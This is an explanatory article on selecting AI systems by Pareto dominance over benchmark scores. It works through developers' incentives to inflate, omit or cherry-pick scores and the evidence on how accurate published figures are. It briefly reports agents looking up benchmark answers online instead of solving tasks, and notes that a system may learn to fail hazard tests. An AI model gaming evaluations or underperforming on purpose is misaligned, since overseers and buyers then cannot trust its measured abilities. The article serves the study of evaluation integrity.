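# Truthful reporting of benchmark scores when AI systems are selected by Pareto dominance

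## What is Pareto selection, and why would a developer misreport to it?

Pareto selection, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a way of choosing among AI systems that differ on several measures. The selector, who may be a buyer, a regulator or an online platform, rejects any system that another beats on every measure, and admits the rest. Many of the scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for marking the answers, used to compare different systems on the same work. Developers commonly run benchmarks on their own systems and publish the results. A selector who uses those results relies on measurements made by developers who want their systems admitted.

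### Dominance and the front

A criterion is one dimension on which systems are compared, oriented so that higher is better. Coding ability already fits this form, but a hazard has to be scored by its absence. For example, *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) describes a safety ranking in Microsoft's model catalogue based on the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful answer from a model. A lower rate is better, so the criterion is the share of attacks that fail. A system's score vector lists its score on each criterion, and the reported vector may differ from the true one.

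One system dominates another when it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of systems that no other system dominates. Pareto selection computes this front from the reported scores and admits exactly the systems on it.

Take three systems, each with a score from 0 to 4 for coding and another for safety, in that order:

A = (3,1), B = (1,3), C = (2,2).

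The numbers come from a proof in *Mechanism Design for Maximum Vectors* (Angel and Bampis, 2019), a theoretical paper on this selection rule; the labels "coding" and "safety" are added here. A beats both B and C on coding but loses to both on safety. B beats C on safety but loses to it on coding. No system dominates another, so all three are on the front. A fourth system at (1,2) would not join them, because C equals it on safety and beats it on coding. Two systems with identical vectors do not dominate each other, since neither is higher on either criterion.

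### Why keep the whole front?

The obvious alternative is to weight the scores, add them up and rank the totals. If coding carries weight w and safety carries 1 − w, the totals are 1 + 2w for A, 3 − 2w for B and 2 for C. A wins when w is above one half, B wins when it is below, and all three tie at exactly one half, so C never wins outright. Yet a hospital that requires at least 2 on both criteria would have to choose C. A selector who acts for many users may have no authority to decide how to balance coding against safety on their behalf, and ranking by weighted totals means making that decision without saying so.

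The people with a stake in the choice disagree. In *ML Compass*, Digalakis, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) distinguish three groups in a typical deployment: users, who care about how well the model does their task; business leaders, who care about its lifetime cost; and regulators or internal compliance teams, who set minimum standards. They note that existing evaluation suites report many measures but give no guidance when no model leads on all of them.

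Dominance requires much less agreement. It uses only the order of the scores on each criterion, so nobody has to say how many points of safety a point of coding is worth, or whether the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 2 to 3. If the scores are true, removing dominated systems also never removes the favourite of a buyer who prefers more of each criterion to less. If that favourite were dominated, some other system would be at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, so the buyer would have preferred it. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) derives a similar result for its own composite index, showing that the candidate with the highest index is always on the Pareto front.

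A system with the sole highest score on one criterion is on the Pareto front however badly it scores on the others, so a system scoring (4,0) would join A, B and C there. Selectors who care about minimum standards therefore apply them before Pareto selection.

### Fronts in use

In *When Is Smaller Greener*, Siraj and Barbati (2026) describe such a staged procedure for choosing the language model behind an AI agent, a program that plans and acts over many steps. The buyer first drops models that break a hard constraint, such as a data-protection rule, then drops dominated ones, and applies weights only if more than one model is left. They note that removing dominated options before weighting is standard practice in decision analysis. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) calls the Pareto set the standard solution concept for choosing among models with conflicting objectives. The selection algorithm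 in *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* always removes dominated candidates.

A few public tools work the same way. In CodeSOTA's *Model Decision Workspace* (2026), users describe the work and set some hard limits, and the tool displays the models that remain on the front. In one example on the site, a large classification job, the limits excluded six candidates and left two, and the tool recommended the one with the better weighted fit. The site is small, and users can ignore its shortlist.

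The better-known fronts are charts, such as those of accuracy against cost in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran 21,730 agent attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000, and computed a front for each benchmark. On a test of scientific data analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 30% and its smaller o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the price. Neither dominates the other, and the researchers leave readers to choose according to their budgets.

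Arena (2026), a site that rates models by users' votes, plots models' ratings against their median cost per task. Its text leaderboard of November 18, 2026 covered 422 models and placed 11 on the Pareto front. The top-rated model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,526 points at five cents a task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked fifth, with 1,507 points at eight cents, but was not on the front because Gemini 4 Carbon had a higher rating and a lower cost. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with 1,480 points, ranked outside the top fifteen but was on the front because every plotted model with a higher rating cost more. Arena left 315 models off the chart because it lacked cost data for them.

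In both of these cases, the organisation that draws the front also gathers the performance scores. Model catalogues mix scores gathered this way with scores that providers report. Microsoft's Foundry catalogue has charts that plot quality against cost, throughput or safety, and according to its guide, a model's page may include both Microsoft's own test results and results reported by the provider. Customers use the charts to choose a model. With the safety chart, Liu suggests they choose either the safest model at a given level of quality or the best-quality model above a given level of safety.

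Government agencies have even looser selection procedures. The US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, runs USAi, a platform where agencies can track costs and measure models for performance, safety and suitability to their own uses (FedTech, 2025). NIST, the federal standards body, has agreed to help with the evaluation methods. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, found that federal guidance only encourages agencies to test an AI product before they award a contract. Officials on one Department of Veterans Affairs project told the auditors that they had struggled to set evaluation factors because they lacked technical expertise.

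So Pareto selection as a binding rule idealises what most selectors do. A place on a published front brings attention and perhaps sales, but seldom a legal right to anything, and even the attention is easy to overrate. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they pick language models. Seven named peer recommendations as their main guide, and five had known little or nothing about the leaderboards beforehand. The participants were recruited largely around one Canadian university, so they don't represent corporate buyers. Still, seven of the eight wanted leaderboards to show cost, the second criterion in most of the fronts above, which suggests some interest in this kind of comparison. The strict rule is worth studying because it makes the developer's incentive clear, and looser uses of the same chart create a weaker form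 of that incentive.

### Why exaggeration pays

Under Pareto selection with no checks or penalties, a higher report can never hurt the developer who makes it. A system that is undominated at its true scores stays undominated when its developer inflates them. Inflation can also help, either by lifting a dominated system onto the front or by pushing a competitor off it. Suppose A's developer reports (3,2) instead of (3,1). A was already on the front, but now it dominates C, which has the same safety score and a lower coding score. C loses its place even though its developer reported truthfully.

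Angel and Bampis point out that if scores have no ceiling, every participant has reason to declare infinity on every criterion. If the scale stops at 4, every developer reports (4,4). Identical vectors do not dominate each other, so the selector admits every system and learns nothing about any of them.

Real developers rarely go that far, if only because customers would notice. They also have subtler means, some of which involve no false statement.

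| How the score misleads | What the developer does | Would a repeat of the test show it? |
|---|---|---|
| False number | Reports 3 where the test gave 2 | Yes |
| Favourable test setting | Reports the result from the conditions that suit the system best | Only under other conditions |
| Omitted result | Leaves out a benchmark or criterion on which the system did badly | Only if someone runs the missing test |
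| Chosen variant | Tests many versions and reports the best, or tests one version and sells another | Only on the version that customers get |
| Benchmark-specific training | Trains the system so that its score rises by more than the ability behind it | No, the score comes out the same |
| Understated hazard | Reports less dangerous behaviour or knowledge than the system has | Yes for a false count, no if the system has learned to fail the test |

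A developer can change an agent's score by choosing the test settings. The score depends on both the model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tasks and carries out its actions. Kapoor and colleagues found that the scaffold changed both accuracy and cost, and that a setting that made models reason longer lowered accuracy in most runs. Before their project, only two of their nine benchmarks had results for at least four of the nine models on a common scaffold. A developer who can choose the scaffold can therefore publish a true score that isn't comparable with any rival's.

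The length of the test tasks can have the same effect. Siraj and Barbati imagine one model that gets each step right 95% of the time and a second that does so 99% of the time but uses ten times the energy per call. On a task of 20 steps, all of which must succeed, the first model finishes about 36% of attempts and the second about 82%. When failed attempts are counted, the first model's energy advantage shrinks from tenfold to about fourfold. At 60 steps, the second model uses less energy per finished task. If the two criteria are reliability and energy per finished task, both models are on the Pareto front at 20 steps but only the second is at 60, so the first model's developer would prefer to publish results from the shorter test.

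Withholding a score works best for specialized models. If A's developer withholds its safety score, a lenient selector might compare A on coding alone, where it leads. A strict selector might count the missing score as zero, but A would stay on the front at (3,0) because neither B nor C reaches 3 on coding. If C's developer did the same, counting the missing score as zero would give (2,0), which A dominates. Arena leaves incomplete entries off its chart, so omitting a cost figure doesn't help a model, but this also removes about three quarters of the models.

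One product name can cover different versions of a model. Kapoor and colleagues report that some providers change the model behind the same access point without notice, and that resellers may serve versions stored at different numerical precision under one name. The purchased system can therefore differ from the tested one even if nobody intends to deceive. Scores can also overstate ability without such intent. The researchers caught agents looking up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the tasks, and they threw out all results from one scaffold after finding that test data had leaked into it.

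On benchmarks that measure hazards, developers have a reason to understate their scores rather than inflate them as usual. One benchmark that Liu describes tests knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A high score there means more dangerous knowledge, so a developer who wants its system to look safe wants a low score. Once the selector reverses the scale so that higher means safer, understating the hazard amounts to overstating safety, and the theory applies to it as it does to any other exaggeration.

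If the selector specifies the benchmark, the setting and the exact version in advance, several of these tactics, such as submitting a score from a different scaffold, amount to reporting a false score. Benchmark-specific training does not make the reported score false under any such specification, because the system does achieve that score.

### What would make honesty the best policy?

A mechanism is a selection rule together with any payments, checks and penalties attached to the reports. The standard example of a mechanism that rewards honesty is the second-price auction for a single item, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

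Suppose the item is worth 10 to one bidder, 7 to another and 4 to a third, and each bids that amount. The first wins, pays 7 and comes out 3 ahead. Any other bid above 7 would have won at the same price, and a bid below 7 would have lost. The second bidder could win only by bidding above 10, and would then pay 10 for something worth 7. Other people's bids set the price, so a bidder's own bid affects only whether that bidder wins, and an honest bid wins exactly when the item is worth more than the price (ties aside). This is true even if the others bid dishonestly.

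That last feature makes the auction truthful, meaning that no participant gains by misreporting, whatever the others report. A mechanism is equilibrium-truthful if no participant gains by misreporting when all the others are honest, which is a weaker condition. For example, a client might ask two laboratories to measure the same sample and pay them only if their figures agree. Each does best to report the true figure if the other does, so honesty is stable once both practise it. But if one has settled on a false figure and the other knows it, the second does best to copy it, so a shared false figure is also stable.

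The difference matters because no mechanism built on Pareto selection can be truthful in the stronger sense, as Angel and Bampis prove for their model of payments. The auction is also more convenient than benchmarks because each bidder reports what winning is worth to them in money, whereas a coding score of 3 is not an amount of money.

### Why the theorem about voting does not settle the matter

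In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about voting rules that pick one winner from three or more possible winners. If voters may rank the options in any order, every such rule either gives some voter a reason to misreport or is a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins. Readers who know this result may suspect that it already settles the question.

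The theorem concerns voters who misstate their preferences. In Pareto selection, developers report on their own candidate systems, and those who misreport misstate how good their systems are. The theorem also relies on voters being able to hold many different rankings. That variety is missing here because each developer is known to want its own system admitted.

Even without the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, we can show that Pareto selection gives developers a reason to misreport when there are no payments, checks or penalties. If, with the rivals' reports fixed, one report would get a system selected and another would not, a developer whose true score vector is the second will send the first. The rule removes this incentive only if a developer's own report has no effect on whether its system is selected, but a selector who ignores the reports cannot identify the Pareto front.

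Their theorem also does not rule out a mechanism that uses payments or evidence. The second-price auction avoids the theorem's conclusion by using payments. A selector with access to an AI system can gather evidence by running the benchmark again, whereas nobody can test whether a voter truly prefers one candidate to another.

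## How small a false claim puts a dominated system on the front?

To get onto the Pareto front, a system has to beat each rival on at least one criterion, by any margin. The criterion can differ from rival to rival. A system also gets in if its scores exactly match those of a rival on the front. The developer of a dominated system can therefore work out from the rivals' scores how much it needs to exaggerate, which is often very little.

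### Reference points

Suppose a newcomer faces two rivals, A = (3,1) and B = (1,3), with coding listed first and safety second. It can beat both on safety, which takes a safety score above 3, or both on coding, which takes a coding score above 3. It can also beat B on coding and A on safety, which takes more than 1 on each criterion. The remaining possibility, beating A on coding and B on safety, takes more than 3 on each, and a system that good has already met the other conditions. That leaves three conditions, each of which amounts to a point that the newcomer must exceed on every criterion:

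(0,3), (1,1) and (3,0).

These are the reference points. Every newcomer exceeds the zeros, because Angel and Bampis, who use the points to set payments, assume that all scores are positive. A newcomer at (2, 1.5) exceeds (1, 1) on both criteria and is on the front. One at (2, 1) exceeds none of the three points on both criteria, and A dominates it.

With two criteria, we can find the reference points by listing the systems on the front in order of rising coding score, which puts their safety scores in falling order. Each neighbouring pair gives a reference point made of the lower of the two coding scores and the lower of the two safety scores, so B and A give (1,1). The ends of the list give two more points, one with the best safety score and a zero for coding, the other with the best coding score and a zero for safety. There is always one more reference point than there are distinct vectors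 on the front.

*Generating Pareto records* (Fill and Naiman, 2019) calls the same points generators and shows how to update them when a system joins. Higher points replace any that the new system exceeds on every criterion. If C = (2,2) joins A and B, the points (1,2) and (2,1) replace (1,1). A system at (1.5, 1.5) would have been on the front before C joined, but C dominates it.

A newcomer has more ways to reach the front when there are more criteria. In an example from Angel and Bampis, the three systems (2,2,2), (1,3,3) and (3,1,1) have seven reference points. One is (2,1,0). A newcomer that scores above 2 on the first criterion beats the first two systems there, and if it also scores above 1 on the second, it beats the third system there, so none of the three dominates it. Seven is one more than twice the size of the front, and *Sharpened localization of the trailing point of the Pareto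 record frontier* (2024) gives the same relation between the average number of reference points and the average front size for random scores on three criteria.

### The smallest sufficient lie

Let v be the true score vector of a dominated system and t a reference point. To clear t, the developer has to raise every score on which v falls short, so the largest single exaggeration it needs is v's largest shortfall below t. It will choose the reference point for which that figure is lowest:

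smallest lie = minimum over t of [ maximum over criteria j of (tⱼ − vⱼ) ].

Any exaggeration slightly above this amount is enough. Take v = (2.9, 0.9), which A dominates.

| Reference point | Shortfall on coding | Shortfall on safety | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,3) | none | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| (1,1) | none | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (3,0) | 0.1 | none | 0.1 |

To put the system on the front, the developer needs to overstate only one score, by slightly more than 0.1, or about one fortieth of the 0-to-4 scale. It can report the true scores of (2.9, 0.9) as either (2.9, 1.01) or (3.01, 0.9).

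Another way to find this figure, without reference points, is to raise all of v's scores by the same amount. The system beats a given rival on at least one criterion once the increase exceeds the rival's smallest lead. It has to do this against every rival, so the smallest lie is set by the largest of these leads. For v = (2.9, 0.9), A leads by 0.1 on both criteria and B does not lead on coding, which again gives 0.1. For a weak system at (0.5, 0.5), A's smallest lead is 0.5, on safety, and B's is 0.5, on coding, so its developer has to exaggerate both scores by slightly more than 0.5.

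Both versions compare a point on the coding score with a point on the safety score, which dominance does not do. If the criteria use different units, the margins first need a common measure, such as how hard each exaggeration would be to detect.

Claiming a record on any one criterion always puts a system on the front, however low its other scores are. The smallest false claim that suffices is therefore never larger than the system's smallest gap to the leader across the criteria. It can be much smaller, as with (0.5, 0.5), which is 2.5 short of a record on either criterion. But a developer who aims for a record needs to know only the best rival score on that criterion.

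Such gaps can be narrow among leading models. Claude Opus 5.5 missed Arena's front but was only 19 points behind the top-rated model. Another 20 points, or about 1.3%, would have put it on the front whatever its cost. Anthropic could not simply have reported a higher rating, because the ratings come from users' votes. A selector who relied on developers' own figures would have to trust that they were accurate to within that margin.

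### More criteria, larger fronts

Adding a criterion never increases the smallest lie needed to put a dominated system on the front. Each rival's lead then has one more margin, so its narrowest margin either shrinks or stays the same. Extra criteria also tend to put more systems on the front without any lying.

How many more depends on how the scores are related. Suppose first that n systems have independent random scores, with no ties, on two criteria, coding and safety. If the systems are ranked by coding from best to worst, the system in place i is on the front only if its safety score is higher than that of every system above it, which has probability 1/i. The expected size of the front is therefore the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or about 5.2 for 100 systems.

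The same argument extends to any number of criteria. Rank the systems on one criterion; the system in place i is on the front if it is on the front of the top i systems as judged by the remaining criteria. Writing E(d, n) for the expected front size with d criteria and n systems, this gives

E(1, n) = 1 and E(d, n) = E(d−1, 1)/1 + E(d−1, 2)/2 + … + E(d−1, n)/n.

Godfrey, Shipley and Gryz (2005) state this recursion, taken from earlier work, in *Maximal Vector Computation in Large Data Sets*. For 100 systems, it gives an expected front of about 14 systems with three criteria, 28 with four and 44 with five. They add that the expected front is smaller when many scores are repeated, as happens with coarse scales.

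With enough criteria, almost no system is dominated. One system beats another on all of d independent criteria with probability 1/2ᵈ, and 100 systems form 9,900 ordered pairs. There are therefore about 1.2 cases of dominance on average with 13 criteria, and fewer than 0.01 with 20. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) proves that, for a large number of systems n, dominance disappears when the number of criteria passes about 2.885 times the natural logarithm of n, which is roughly 13 for 100 systems. A selector who used 20 unrelated criteria would admit nearly every system, so developers would rarely need to lie to be selected.

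Real scores are far from independent, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study of 591 language models by Ilić and Gignac, which found an average correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks.

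Correlation of this kind shrinks the front. For two criteria with normally distributed scores and correlation ρ, Cristi, Kong and Zhang (2026), in *The Pareto Secretary Problem*, show that the expected front size grows like a · ln n, where

a = 1 − ρ · arccos(ρ) / √(1 − ρ²).

With no correlation, a is 1. At ρ = 0.73, a is about 0.2, so the front grows about a fifth as fast. The formula describes very large fields and is too crude to give the actual front size for 100 systems. At a correlation of exactly 1, the best system dominates all the others, and another developer has to claim to be at least as good to join it on the front.

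*Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) also found a small front, using a method that identifies the front from users' votes between pairs of answers. With coding, mathematics and instruction-following as the criteria, the front contained three models, even though the method excludes a model only if another is strictly better on all three criteria.

Negative correlation enlarges the front. At ρ = −0.5, a is about 2.2, and at −1 every system is on the front. Low cost and capability are negatively correlated, since better models tend to be more expensive. Of the 107 Arena models with cost data, 11 are on the front, about twice the 5 expected if scores were independent. Several capability benchmarks from the same family therefore add few systems to the front, while a criterion that trades off against capability adds many.

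### Compared with rankings that aggregate

Most leaderboards instead combine the scores into one ranking, where a single inflated score usually helps a system much less. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated the smallest number of a benchmark's datasets that a developer would have to train a model on to bring it to first place. They did this for each model in the published scores from two collections of tests, MMLU (22 models, 57 school and professional subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models, 24 reasoning tasks). They assumed that training on a dataset would raise the model's score there to 100% and leave all other scores unchanged.

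They did this for four ways of ranking. Two use the mean or the median of a model's scores. Mean win rate is the share of models that a model equals or beats on a dataset, averaged over all datasets. Pairwise majority puts a model first if it equals or beats each rival, taken separately, on at least half the datasets. The table gives the number of datasets needed for the median model.

| Ranking rule | MMLU (57 datasets) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 datasets) |
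|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Mean win rate is the hardest to manipulate on both benchmarks. One perfect score can raise a mean a lot if the old score was low, but under mean win rate the gain on each dataset is limited to the rivals overtaken there. These figures describe a typical model, and strong models have a smaller gap to close. On MMLU, false scores on five or fewer datasets would be enough for 14% of the models under the mean and 5% under mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, which has thousands of mostly weaker entries, the share is about 1% or less under every rule.

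The calculation depends only on the altered scores, so it also applies to a developer who reports false perfect scores without any training. Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions favour a developer who does train on leaked test data, because that data may raise a score only partly and can harm performance on other tasks. The true numbers would then be higher.

If the selector instead treated each dataset as a criterion and kept the Pareto front, a false perfect score on one dataset would be enough. That score would be the sole highest on the dataset unless a rival also had a perfect score, and a model with the sole highest score on any criterion is always on the front. So the typical model would need one false MMLU score to reach the front, compared with 16 to reach first place by the mean.

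A place on the front means much less than first place in a ranking, however, because only one model can normally be first, while a front drawn over dozens of criteria may include most of the models. A fairer conclusion is that Pareto selection does little to stop false claims from getting models onto the front, and that this matters most where admission is itself the goal, as with an approved list of suppliers.

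The front is also computationally easier to manipulate than mean win rate. Gordienko and colleagues prove that finding the cheapest set of datasets to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known efficient method works in every case, although standard software solved the cases they studied. Finding the smallest false claim that puts a system on the front takes only one pass through the rivals' scores.

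### How a false report removes honest rivals

Inflating A's safety score can also push the honestly reported C = (2,2) off the front. For example, if A is reported as (3, 2.5) instead of (3,1), it dominates C, but B stays on the front because its safety score of 3 is still the highest.

A system generally has to exaggerate more to exclude a rival from the front than to avoid being dominated by that rival. It can get onto the front by beating each rival on just one criterion, but to exclude a rival it has to match or beat that rival on all of them. It therefore has to make up the rival's widest lead rather than its narrowest. C leads A by 1 on safety, so A has to claim at least 2 there. B leads A by 2, so a claim of (3,3) would leave A alone on the front.

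The difference almost disappears when two systems are nearly equal. The system at (2.9, 0.9) is worse than A on both criteria, but if its developer exaggerates each score by about 0.1 and reports (3.01, 1), it joins the front and displaces A.

Fill and Naiman simulated 100,000 successive arrivals on a two-criterion front with independent random scores, so no arrival was aimed at displacing another system. About half of the arrivals displaced no system, a quarter displaced one, an eighth displaced two, and so on. This suggests that a developer that exaggerates only enough to get onto the front would often displace nobody. But a developer that wants to displace a particular competitor can choose its report to do so.

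C's developer, now excluded, has a reason to lie as well. Against B and A's false report of (3, 2.5), the reference points are (0, 3), (1, 2.5) and (3, 0), and C's safety score is 0.5 below that of the middle point. When A's report was honest, C was on the front without exaggerating. Now its developer can get it back on only by claiming a safety score above 2.5 or a coding score above 3, or by copying a rival's report.

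## How accurate are the scores that developers publish?

Exaggerating a score by one or two points can be enough to put a dominated system on the Pareto front, so a selector needs published scores to be accurate to about that margin. On popular question-and-answer benchmarks, independent re-tests usually come within a few points of the developer's figure. Larger gaps occur on other benchmarks, often because the developer and the re-tester ran the test differently. Developers also leave out results, and re-testing the published ones cannot reveal these omissions.

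### Re-tests of published scores

Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, compared developers' published scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. Mistral had published no GPQA score, so Epoch used an outside evaluator's figure that Mistral had endorsed. The table shows the other seven developers.

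| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |

The developers' figures are 1.1 points higher on average. Epoch found no statistically significant difference for any model and concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. But its scores have standard errors of 2 to 3 points, so a developer's figure would have to be about 4 to 6 points too high for the difference to be significant. The comparison is good evidence against large exaggerations on this benchmark, but it can't rule out small ones. Six of the seven differences favour the developer. If errors in either direction were equally likely, six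 or more would favour the developer about one time in sixteen.

*Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026), a project from the SPAR research fellowship programme, found a larger gap in a larger comparison. It matched 194 scores published by developers on 15 benchmarks with independent scores for the same models. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.51 to 6.55). This gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

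Misreporting may account for only part of those 5 points. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, language models matched the names of systems and benchmarks across three databases and, where records were incomplete, judged whether two tests used the same method. The project's audit listed 27 problems, including a bias towards model variants that reason at length. The page also gives 0.2 points as the typical gap, which is consistent with an average of 5.0 only if a minority of large gaps raises the average.

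Most scores have no second measurement to compare them with. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Not all of these cases compare a developer with an independent tester, so they show how much scores vary rather than how often developers exaggerate.

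The re-tests therefore cover a small and unusual part of the published scores. They concentrate on well-known models and popular benchmarks, where developers have the most reason to expect a check, so scores elsewhere could be less accurate.

### How test settings change a score

A lower score on a re-test does not prove that the developer's number is false, because the tester may have given the model different instructions, tools or computing time. Epoch AI's guide to running benchmarks describes several such effects. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a comparison of companies that host the same downloadable model. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares mathematics scores with and without the developer's own prompt. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation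 metrics* (Forlini, 2026) gives two results for one OpenAI model on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark.

| What changed | Benchmark and model | Effect on the score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and sampling settings | GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss | 74% to 80%, within chance variation | Epoch AI |
| Prompt | Three mathematics contests, GLM-5.2 | 5–10% lower without the developer's prompt | CAISI |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Differences of up to 11% and 15% | Epoch AI |
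| Software interface to the model | tau-bench (conversations with simulated users), MiniMax's model | 23 points, by MiniMax's account | Epoch AI |
| Hosting company | AIME 2025 (mathematics contest), gpt-oss-120B | 80% to 93.3% | Willison |
| Tools supplied | ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra | 63% or 99.9% | Forlini |

The foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3 tested Astra itself and measured scores of 63% with the benchmark's standard tools and 99.9% with a more powerful set. Both figures are accurate. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement gave 99.99%.

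That announcement also stated that scores were the maximum at any level of reasoning effort. Reporting the maximum can raise a score through chance as well as favourable conditions. If repeated runs of a test vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five runs will be about 2.3 points above the model's average. Reuel and a Stanford colleague told Forlini that developers can re-run evaluations under different conditions very quickly, and that higher scores are better for marketing.

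OpenAI changed several figures after publishing them. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. On a mathematics benchmark, the score for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Developers often publish rivals' scores next to their own, and an error in a rival's score can change the Pareto front just as an inflated score for their own model can.

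Some errors come from the test setup. The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a coding model, beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench before an outside developer found that the test environment was apparently misconfigured. Because of technical trouble, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems on two of its models. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could have scored from 67% to 71% on the full set.

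Outside testers can show that a published score is false only if they know which settings produced it. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it reported 65% on GPQA Diamond, but Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3, over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the gap to settings but could not identify the specific cause because, it noted, testers often don't publish their prompts. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they examined lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. When a developer and an outside party both reported a result, the outside party supplied 16.6% of those details and the developer supplied none.

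### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The Decoder reported that o3 scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished and very difficult mathematics problems on which no other model had then passed 2%. OpenAI released o3 to the public the following April. Two days later Epoch AI, which had created the benchmark, reported that the released model scored about 10% in its own test.

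OpenAI had given some warning that its figure was a best case. TechCrunch's story, as reprinted by BusinessGhana, quotes OpenAI's research chief as saying that o3 got over 25% with "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a lot of computing power while answering. The results OpenAI published in December also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's.

The o3 that OpenAI released to the public was also a different model from the one it had previewed, with less computing power available for each answer. OpenAI confirmed this, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI researcher, said that the company had made the product cheaper to run and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology. On ARC Prize's own puzzles, the preview scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with much more, while the released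 model scored 41% and 53% at its low and medium settings. ARC Prize tested both models itself, so the drop had nothing to do with who reported the score.

Epoch also used a newer version of FrontierMath, with 290 problems instead of the 180 in OpenAI's. If the new version kept the old problems, the change can't account for the whole gap, because a model that solved 25.2% of the first 180 and none of the 110 additions would still score about 16%. The rest of the gap would have to come from the model, its tools, the amount of computing it used or chance.

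OpenAI tested an expensive preview on the earlier problems and Epoch tested the product on the later ones, so both figures can be accurate. A buyer choosing among products in April 2025 needed Epoch's figure. The same disagreement had arisen over o3-mini, a smaller model. OpenAI reported 32% with a programming tool and Epoch measured 11% with its own scaffold, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*.

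OpenAI's role in the benchmark made its figure harder to trust. Epoch AI disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the questions, and had access to all the problems and solutions except a holdout of 50. This does not show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Both scores also rest on flawed questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 correction of errors in 42% of the problems. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the corrected benchmark.

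### Do models do better on the benchmarks that developers report?

If developers train for particular benchmarks, or report only the flattering ones, models should look more capable on reported benchmarks than on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested this with a statistical model that puts 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

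score(m, b) = σ(αᵦ(Cₘ − Dᵦ)),

where Cₘ is the model's capability, Dᵦ is the benchmark's difficulty and αᵦ sets how quickly the score rises with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and it equals one half when capability and difficulty are equal.

They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score on it. Benchmarks that none of the eight had reported tended to be newer and harder, so they kept only benchmarks created since 2024. From these, they chose the nine reported and ten unreported benchmarks that covered the most models, and estimated every model's capability from each group separately.

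Two separate estimates have different zeros and units, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. To align them, the researchers placed one benchmark in both groups, and they repeated the calculation with each benchmark in turn as the shared one. On average, models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. Leading models had been improving by 0.55 units a year, so the difference equals about eleven weeks of progress.

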